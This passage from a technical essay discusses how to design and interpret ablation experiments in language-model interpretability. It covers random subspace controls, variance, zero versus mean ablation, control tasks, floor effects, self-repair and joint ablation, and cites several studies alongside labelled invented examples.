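Nadaf also drew the random control only once, but in the fine-tuning experiment this matters less than the mismatch in energy. The share of any fixed direction that such a random subspace contains varies across draws with a standard deviation of only 0.055 percentage points, so another draw would almost certainly have missed the important directions too. This is a geometric argument, not a measurement, and a single draw gives a p-value of 0.5 at best. Nadaf also ablated the persona subspaces in a model that was already misaligned, which lowered the misalignment rate from 27.9% to 17.7%, compared with 28.2% under the random control. More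 draws would have required no extra training in that test, whereas in the fine-tuning experiment they would have required more runs.

Stricter controls need more random draws because their results vary more from draw to draw. A random six-dimensional subspace within the space of ten principal components contains on average 60% of the squared length of any fixed direction in that space, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. One draw may therefore remove much more of an important direction than another. Results also vary between draws when researchers ablate randomly chosen attention heads, since a few heads may matter much more than the rest.

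Drawing more random subspaces makes the estimate more precise but doesn't correct for an unsuitable control. A comparison with a thousand uniformly random subspaces could give a p-value of 0.001 for a learned subspace whose only special property is its high energy.

### Variation across subspaces, prompts and training runs

The measured damage from random ablation varies with the subspaces and with the prompts. If N random subspaces are tested on the same M prompts, the variance of the average drop is roughly

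σ²_subspace / N + σ²_prompt / M

Suppose the standard deviation is 10 points between subspaces and 40 points between prompts. With one subspace and 400 prompts, the standard error is √(100 + 4), or 10.2 points. Testing that subspace on 40,000 prompts lowers it only to 10.0, while testing 25 subspaces on the original 400 prompts lowers it to 2.8.

A narrow confidence interval can overstate how precisely researchers know the effect of random ablation. Nadaf's random control had a misalignment rate 0.993 times that of ordinary fine-tuning, with a 95% interval from 0.924 to 1.070. That interval comes from resampling 83 groups of prompts, so it reflects uncertainty about one random subspace and omits the variation between random subspaces. All three fine-tuning runs in the experiment used the same random draw.

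Nadaf's main comparison uses 2,100 answers per condition, but many of these are repeated answers to the same question and tend to resemble each other. Nadaf therefore averages within each group of prompts first. Treating the answers as independent would have made the interval too narrow.

Results also vary between training runs. Gokul and Meher tested whether predicting the state of the sheet helps a model with rotary embeddings follow longer series of folds. In a comparison across individual test problems, they found a gain of 0.016 (p = 0.036). Across three training runs, the average gain was 0.008 with a standard deviation of 0.006, and they calculate that they would need five runs to detect an effect of that size reliably. Only the comparison across runs addresses whether newly trained models would show the same gain, because the comparison across problems concerns the particular models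 they trained.

The choice of prompts can also create apparent damage. *H-Probes* measured ablation only on school maths problems that the model had originally answered correctly. The reasoning model lost 5.49% of its correct answers when the distance probe's subspace was removed and 2.75% when a random subspace was removed. These percentages fit 20 and 10 lost answers out of 364. Removing the depth direction as well reduced the loss to 16 answers, which suggests that differences of a few answers are mostly noise. The result was much clearer in a chat model, where the percentages fit 103 and 19 lost answers out of 305.

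On questions that started out correct, an ablation can only lower accuracy or leave it unchanged. Another test in the same paper asked for the common ancestor of two nodes and included questions that the model had originally got wrong:

| Ablation | Correct answers lost (of 33) | Wrong answers corrected (of 49) | Accuracy on all 82 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 40.2% |
| Probe subspace | 16 | 16 | 40.2% |
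| Random subspace | 9 | 11 | 42.7% |

The random ablation seems harmful on the originally correct questions, with a loss of 27%, but it slightly improved accuracy over all the questions. The probe ablation changed more answers than the random one but caused no net loss, so this test shows that removing the probe subspace disturbs the model's answers, but not that the model needs the subspace to answer correctly.

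## How to read an accuracy collapse, or its absence

Ablating a learned subspace may reduce accuracy a lot or very little, and so may ablating random subspaces of the same size. Each combination of results fits more than one explanation of how the model works. The table lists those explanations and the measurements that would help to choose between them.

| Result | Accounts that remain open | Measurements that would help |
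|---|---|---|
| Only the learned subspace hurts | The model needs the variable; it needs something else in the subspace; the ablation broke the answer format or produced an abnormal state | Mean and resampled ablation; scores over the possible answers; control tasks |
| Both hurt | The ablation removes too much of the state; any disturbance at this site does damage; the learned subspace is special, but accuracy is already at chance | Fewer dimensions; log-probabilities |
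| Neither hurts | The model doesn't use the subspace; it has another copy; later layers compensate; the task is too easy for accuracy to change | Log-probabilities; the refit check; joint ablation |
| Accuracy rises | The subspace interferes with the task; the model has switched to an easier task; the rise is noise | Scores for every requirement of the task; random controls; new questions |

### An invented example of a collapse

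The numbers in this example are invented. A model answers 1,000 questions about dates, each with four lettered options, and gets 800 right, so its clean accuracy is 80%. Chance is 25%. Setting a learned four-dimensional subspace to zero lowers accuracy to 30%. Separately ablating each of 99 random four-dimensional subspaces lowers accuracy by 4 percentage points on average and by at most 9.

The learned drop is 50 points. The chance-normalised drop is 50/55 = 0.91, compared with 4/55 = 0.07 for the average random subspace, and the p-value is 0.01. The model clearly does much worse with these four coordinates at zero. Further checks could still change what we conclude from that:

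| Test | Clean accuracy | Accuracy after ablation | Chance-normalised drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date questions, answers as written, zero ablation | 80% | 30% | 0.91 |
| Date questions, most probable of the four letters, zero ablation | 80% | 52% | 0.51 |
| Date questions, most probable of the four letters, mean ablation | 80% | 58% | 0.40 |
| Price questions, most probable of the four letters, mean ablation | 78% | 74% | 0.08 |

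Almost half of the original drop came from answers that weren't one of the four letters. A smaller part came from using zero instead of the mean. The remaining drop of 0.40 is five times as large as the drop on price questions, so the subspace seems to matter more for dates. But the model keeps 60% of its above-chance accuracy without the subspace, so the effect is much weaker than it appeared in the first row. We would need to rescore the random subspaces in the same way before comparing them with the later rows.

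### Broken answers and abnormal states

An ablation can stop a model from writing a valid answer without removing the information needed to answer correctly. This may have happened in the calendar experiment, where Gemma's answers no longer began with a whole number. Comparing the probabilities of all possible answers, whether or not the model would have written any of them, is better than scoring only the valid answers, because the questions that still get a valid answer may be the easy ones.

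Zero ablation can also add false information. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, place every ablation of a coordinate on one scale. They take two inputs with opposite answers, whose values along the coordinate are a and a′, with midpoint m. Replacing a with a value v then gives a dose of

λ = 2(m − v) / (a′ − a)

A dose of 1 keeps the original value, 0 removes the difference between the two inputs, and −1 substitutes the value from the opposite input.

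Suppose the coordinate is 5 for true statements and 3 for false ones. Mean ablation sets it to the midpoint, 4, which is a dose of 0 for both. Zero ablation sets it to 0, which is a dose of −4 for true statements and +4 for false ones. That value is on the "false" side of the midpoint, four times as far from it as the value for a real false statement. Later layers would therefore receive an exaggerated "false" signal on every input, and accuracy could fall even if other parts of the state carried enough information for the right answer.

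Mean ablation avoids this exaggeration, but its value of 4 doesn't occur for either kind of statement. Resampled ablation copies the coordinate from another input, so its value always occurs naturally. However, if true and false statements are equally common, half of those inputs will supply the opposite value, which could cause errors even if the model doesn't need the coordinate. If all three methods cause similar drops in accuracy, an abnormal value is a less likely explanation.

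*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* compares zero and mean ablation across five models and six tasks. It ablates circuits, sets of components that seem important for a task, and random sets with the same size and mix of component types. Its necessity score is how much more accuracy is lost by ablating the circuit than by ablating the random set, as a fraction of clean accuracy.

With one of the study's two methods for finding circuits, those made of attention heads and whole MLP blocks scored an average of 0.56 under zero ablation and 0.59 under mean ablation. Across pairs of tasks, the drops under the two ablations had a correlation of 0.97. Circuits made of individual MLP neurons averaged 0.49 under both. But with the other method, the neuron score in Llama-3.2-3B Instruct fell from 0.49 to 0.36 under mean ablation.

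These results make it unlikely that the use of zeros produced the study's main findings. They don't show whether the same is true for subspaces, because the study ablates components. Ablating a component removes what it writes in every direction, whereas ablating a subspace removes what all earlier components have written along a few directions.

### Control tasks

Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, tests for general damage by ablating the same components on a second task. The paper also ablates components rather than subspaces, here the 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small. The main task is continuing a repeated sequence of four words, and the control task is adding two numbers between 1 and 20.

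Huang chose the five heads whose removal did the most damage on half of the copying examples, then tested them on the other half. Removing one of these heads lowered the log-probability of the right word by 0.412 on average, compared with 0.029 for random heads and 0.051 for random heads from the same layers. None of 1,000 random sets of five heads had as large an effect as the chosen set, so the chosen heads easily passed the test against random components.

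Removing the same heads also impaired arithmetic, the control task. Their effect on copying exceeded their effect on arithmetic by only 0.139, so removing them must have lowered the log-probability of the right sums by about 0.273, two thirds of the drop for copying. The difference between the two effects was not clearly larger than it was for random heads (p = 0.078), and the evidence was weaker in a larger run with 500 examples (p = 0.274). In DistilGPT2, a smaller model, the heads did pass this test. Huang used only zero ablation and acknowledges that part of the effect may come from the unusual activations it produces.

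An error in the ablation code can also produce a convincing result. Huang found that an existing program zeroed part of the attention layer's output after the layer had mixed all its heads together, so it didn't remove any single head. The measured effects had almost no correlation with the correct ones (0.057), and the two sets of top five heads had none in common. For a subspace, one can check that Uᵀh is zero, or equal to its mean, in the vector that the next layer reads.

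*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* runs the control in the other direction. It keeps the task fixed and ablates the circuits found for the other five tasks. This has the advantage that every comparison uses the same questions and the same clean accuracy, whereas two different tasks may differ in how easily accuracy falls. The specificity gap is the drop from a task's own circuit minus the average drop from the others, in percentage points:

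| Units in the circuit | Gap, first method of finding circuits | Gap, second method |
|---|---|---|
| Attention heads and MLP blocks | 0.7 | 5.4 |
| MLP neurons | 29.4 | 26.8 |

With the first method, ablating the circuits made of heads and blocks did far more damage than ablating random sets, but ablating circuits for unrelated tasks did almost the same damage. This is largely because the circuits overlap. In Llama-3.2-3B, all six tasks shared 17 components, 14 of them MLP blocks. Such components may be necessary for a task without being specific to it. The neuron circuits were much more specific, and their gaps grew slightly under mean ablation, to 36.1 and 30.7 points.

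The corresponding control for a learned date subspace is the one described earlier, a subspace trained in the same way on an irrelevant target. If researchers instead ablate the date subspace while the model performs other tasks, a good control task has the same answer format and similar accuracy without ablation, so that broken formatting would affect both tasks equally.

### When accuracy has no room to fall

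Huang's control task also shows a floor effect. GPT-2 small answered none of the addition questions correctly, so its accuracy on them could not fall, but the log-probability of the correct sums did. A researcher who measured only accuracy would have found no damage to arithmetic and might have concluded that the heads were specific to copying.

A task can also be too easy. GPT-2 copied the right word 99.5% of the time, with an average log-probability of −0.83, or a typical probability of about 44%. A further drop of 0.412 in log-probability would lower the typical probability to about 29%. The right word could easily still be the most probable, so accuracy might hardly change.

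Floor effects also hide differences between large drops. Suppose, in the invented date experiment, that removing 100 dimensions leaves accuracy at 26% for the learned subspace and 28% for random ones. The chance-normalised drops are 0.98 and 0.95, which is little evidence about whether the learned subspace matters more. It would be more informative to repeat the test with fewer dimensions, until random ablations barely reduce accuracy. If no number of dimensions achieves this, the site may be too sensitive for this kind of test.

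Log-probabilities can distinguish two ablations that both reduce accuracy to chance, but they have no lower limit, so a few extremely improbable answers can dominate the average. A low log-probability for the right answer may also mean that the model is confidently wrong, not that it has lost the information. Reporting the median, along with the accuracy among the possible answers, helps with both problems.

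Low clean accuracy affects the necessity score too. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Gemma-2-2B scored 51% on true-or-false logic questions, about what guessing would give. Ablation was therefore almost certain to have a near-zero effect, which is no evidence that the components were unnecessary.

### Self-repair after an ablation

If neither the learned nor the random ablation lowers accuracy, the model may not use the learned subspace, it may have another copy of the information, or later layers may make up for what the ablation removed. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) measured compensation by later layers across a whole model. Researchers had already seen "backup" heads in GPT-2 small.

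They used a 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinchilla family and 1,209 prompts that ask for a fact. They replaced one layer's output at a time with that layer's output on other prompts, and measured each layer's direct effect on the logit (the score before conversion to a probability) of the model's preferred next token. The direct effect reaches the output without passing through later layers, while the total effect also includes the changes the ablation causes in those layers.

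For most layers, the total effect of removing the layer was smaller than its direct effect, although we would expect it to be at least as large for a useful layer because later layers also lose an input. When the researchers ablated the attention layer at depth 18, for example, the attention layer at depth 20 contributed more. Some late MLPs, which normally lower the score of the preferred token, lowered it less. In the middle layers, these two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit, so removing a layer that directly contributed 10 to the logit would lower the final value by only about 3.

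McGrath and colleagues therefore warn against treating a weak ablation effect as evidence that a component is unimportant. Their model was trained without dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, so dropout can't be the only cause of self-repair. They studied whole layers and left open whether self-repair also happens when individual directions are ablated.

In 2026, Ahmad and colleagues tested individual directions in four models that judged whether statements were true. In each model, one or two MLP neurons carried slightly more than half of the effect on the answer. They changed these neurons by different amounts and measured how directions in later layers responded. Of 81 such directions, 68 responded roughly in proportion to the change. Of those 68, 52 were "counterweights", which oppose the signal in the intact model and oppose it less when the signal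 weakens.

On this account, self-repair can occur without a component that detects damage and switches on. If a neuron adds 10 to the right answer and a counterweight subtracts 3, the total is 7. Removing the neuron also removes the counterweight's subtraction, so the total falls to 0. The loss is 7, although the neuron directly contributed 10. The same proportional rule predicted responses to intermediate doses fairly well, with R² between 0.65 and 0.91 depending on the model, but Ahmad and colleagues note that other smooth curves might fit too.

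Both kinds of response can occur in the same model. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) describes removing ten retrieval heads, which copy information from earlier in the text, from Pythia-410M one after another. As more heads were removed, backup heads contributed more, and heads that normally suppress copying did so less. By the tenth removal, almost none of this suppression remained.

Compensation can also begin in the next layer. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found that in five of seven model families, each layer tends to partly reverse what the previous one wrote, even without intervention. When they removed a layer's contribution from the next layer's input, the next layer could instead write in the direction of the missing contribution. They caution that this may be a separate self-repair mechanism, and that removing a whole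 contribution puts the model in an unnatural state.

Their analysis of Llama 3.1 8B suggests another way for an ablation to have no effect. They estimated how a layer responds to a small change in its input. Along some directions the response was about −1 times the change, so the layer cancelled it. Along others it was about +0.5 times, so the change grew by half. If a learned subspace lies along the cancelled directions, the next layer will largely undo its ablation. It will also largely undo a swap, so this explanation doesn't fit a subspace that changes the answer when swapped but does no damage when ablated.

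### Joint ablation

In the two-copy network, only ablating both copies together shows that the network needs the bit. For two candidate subspaces A and B, the interaction is

drop from A and B together − drop from A alone − drop from B alone

In another invented example, ablating A lowers accuracy by 2 points, ablating B lowers it by 3, and ablating both lowers it by 50. The interaction is 45 points. Accuracy seems to depend on something that either subspace can supply.

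*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) studied how backup attention heads compensate for removed ones in GPT-2 small on the Mary and John task. Three heads help write the right name, but removing all three changed the model's 2.57-logit preference for that name by only 0.28 logits, because eight backup heads made up for most of the loss. Removing the three main heads and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

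Gong and colleagues also prove that measuring single components in the intact model isn't always enough to identify a backup. A perfectly dormant backup and a useless component can have the same activations, the same gradients and no effect when ablated. They therefore remove the main components first, then look for others whose ablation effect has grown. Their method ranked the eight backup heads above other heads 94% of the time, against 67% for the best method that used only the intact model.

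To test whether this was a general response to damage, the researchers searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for those closest to the main heads in depth, damage to the task and effect on the output. Removing these sets instead of the main heads reduced the score to 40%, slightly worse than the 50% expected from random ranking. The backups therefore responded to the loss of particular heads. Much of the recovery also stopped when the researchers kept the outputs of the heads the method had found at their original values, which is evidence that these heads' response caused the recovery.

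To apply this to subspaces, researchers could ablate the first subspace, A, learn a second subspace, B, from the ablated model, and then ablate both. They could also ablate A again at later layers, in case those layers write the same information back. Either way, the random control has to ablate the same total number of directions at the same layers. Ablating A together with a random subspace the size of B would also show whether B in particular matters.

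A large interaction in accuracy can occur without two copies. Suppose the right answer leads by 5 logits, and two unrelated subspaces each contribute 3 logits to that lead. Ablating either one leaves a lead of 2, so the model still answers correctly, but ablating both leaves −1, so it answers incorrectly. Accuracy shows a strong interaction even though the two effects on the lead simply add (3 + 3 = 6). Gong and colleagues avoided this problem by measuring logits.

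Counterweights can produce an interaction even in logits. In the example above, removing the neuron lowers the total by 7 and removing only the counterweight raises it by 3, so the single effects add up to a drop of 4. Removing both lowers the total by 7, which is 3 more than that sum. But this is no more damage than removing the neuron alone does, whereas removing two real copies does more damage than removing either one. All three drops are therefore worth reporting, not just the interaction.

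Ablating the same directions for every input can also produce a null result. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* reports ablating sparse autoencoder features in Gemma-2-2B on the Mary and John task. Ablating the 256 features that many examples shared left accuracy at 100%, while ablating each example's own most important features lowered the log-probability of the right name by 12 to 20. The study concludes that the shared features represent the sentence template and that the features that select the name vary between examples. This is plausible, but each example's own set was at least four times as large, so the size of the ablation may explain part of the difference.

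### When accuracy rises

*Beyond Accuracy* tested whether suppressing a language subspace helps Qwen2.5-7B to solve maths problems in eleven languages. The idea behind such interventions is that differences between languages interfere with a shared reasoning process. The researchers partly removed the subspace in the middle layers, where this reasoning might take place, and amplified it in the last layers, where the model prepares its output. They tried 37 versions, and scored both whether the answer was right and whether it was in the language of the problem:

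| Version | Right answers | Answers in the right language | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 62.80% | 99.82% | 62.62% |
| Highest accuracy (ten dimensions) | 65.75% | 80.58% | 53.82% |
| Highest joint score (one dimension) | 64.47% | 99.31% | 64.22% |

The most accurate version gained almost 3 points, but about 12% of its answers were correct but not identifiably in the requested language. Counting those as failures turns the gain into a loss of almost 9 points. The one-dimensional version improved this joint score by 1.60 points, but the researchers chose it on the same benchmark they used to evaluate it, so it needs a test on new problems.

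The rise is also poor evidence that the model reasons better without language information, because new probes in the study's refit check still identified the language at least 99.7% of the time.

The researchers then reproduced the trade-off without editing any activations. They left each problem in its original language but put the worked examples and the answer cue in English or Chinese. Across the nine other languages, using English raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy by 1.78 points but lowered the share of answers in the right language by 65 points and the joint score by 40. Using Chinese raised accuracy by 3.42 points and lowered the other two measures by 95 and 58. So moving the model towards a language it does better in is enough to produce a gain of this size.

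An instruction can prevent the language switching that English examples can cause. In another model, GLM-Z1, English examples reduced the joint score from 70.4% to 14.7%, and adding an instruction to answer in the original language brought it back to 72.5%. A second run gave 73.8% with the original prompt and 72.0% with English examples and the instruction, so the instruction restored the joint score but didn't reliably raise it above the original prompt's score.

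Answer length may explain part of the rise in Qwen. The researchers cut off each answer at 512 tokens, and without any intervention 79% of the Telugu answers and 37% of the Bengali ones reached that limit. If the intervention made the model answer in a language that needs fewer tokens, more answers could have finished before the cutoff. Repeating the experiment with a higher limit would test this. None of the 37 versions used a random subspace, so we also don't know how much the same kind of edit along arbitrary directions would have changed accuracy.
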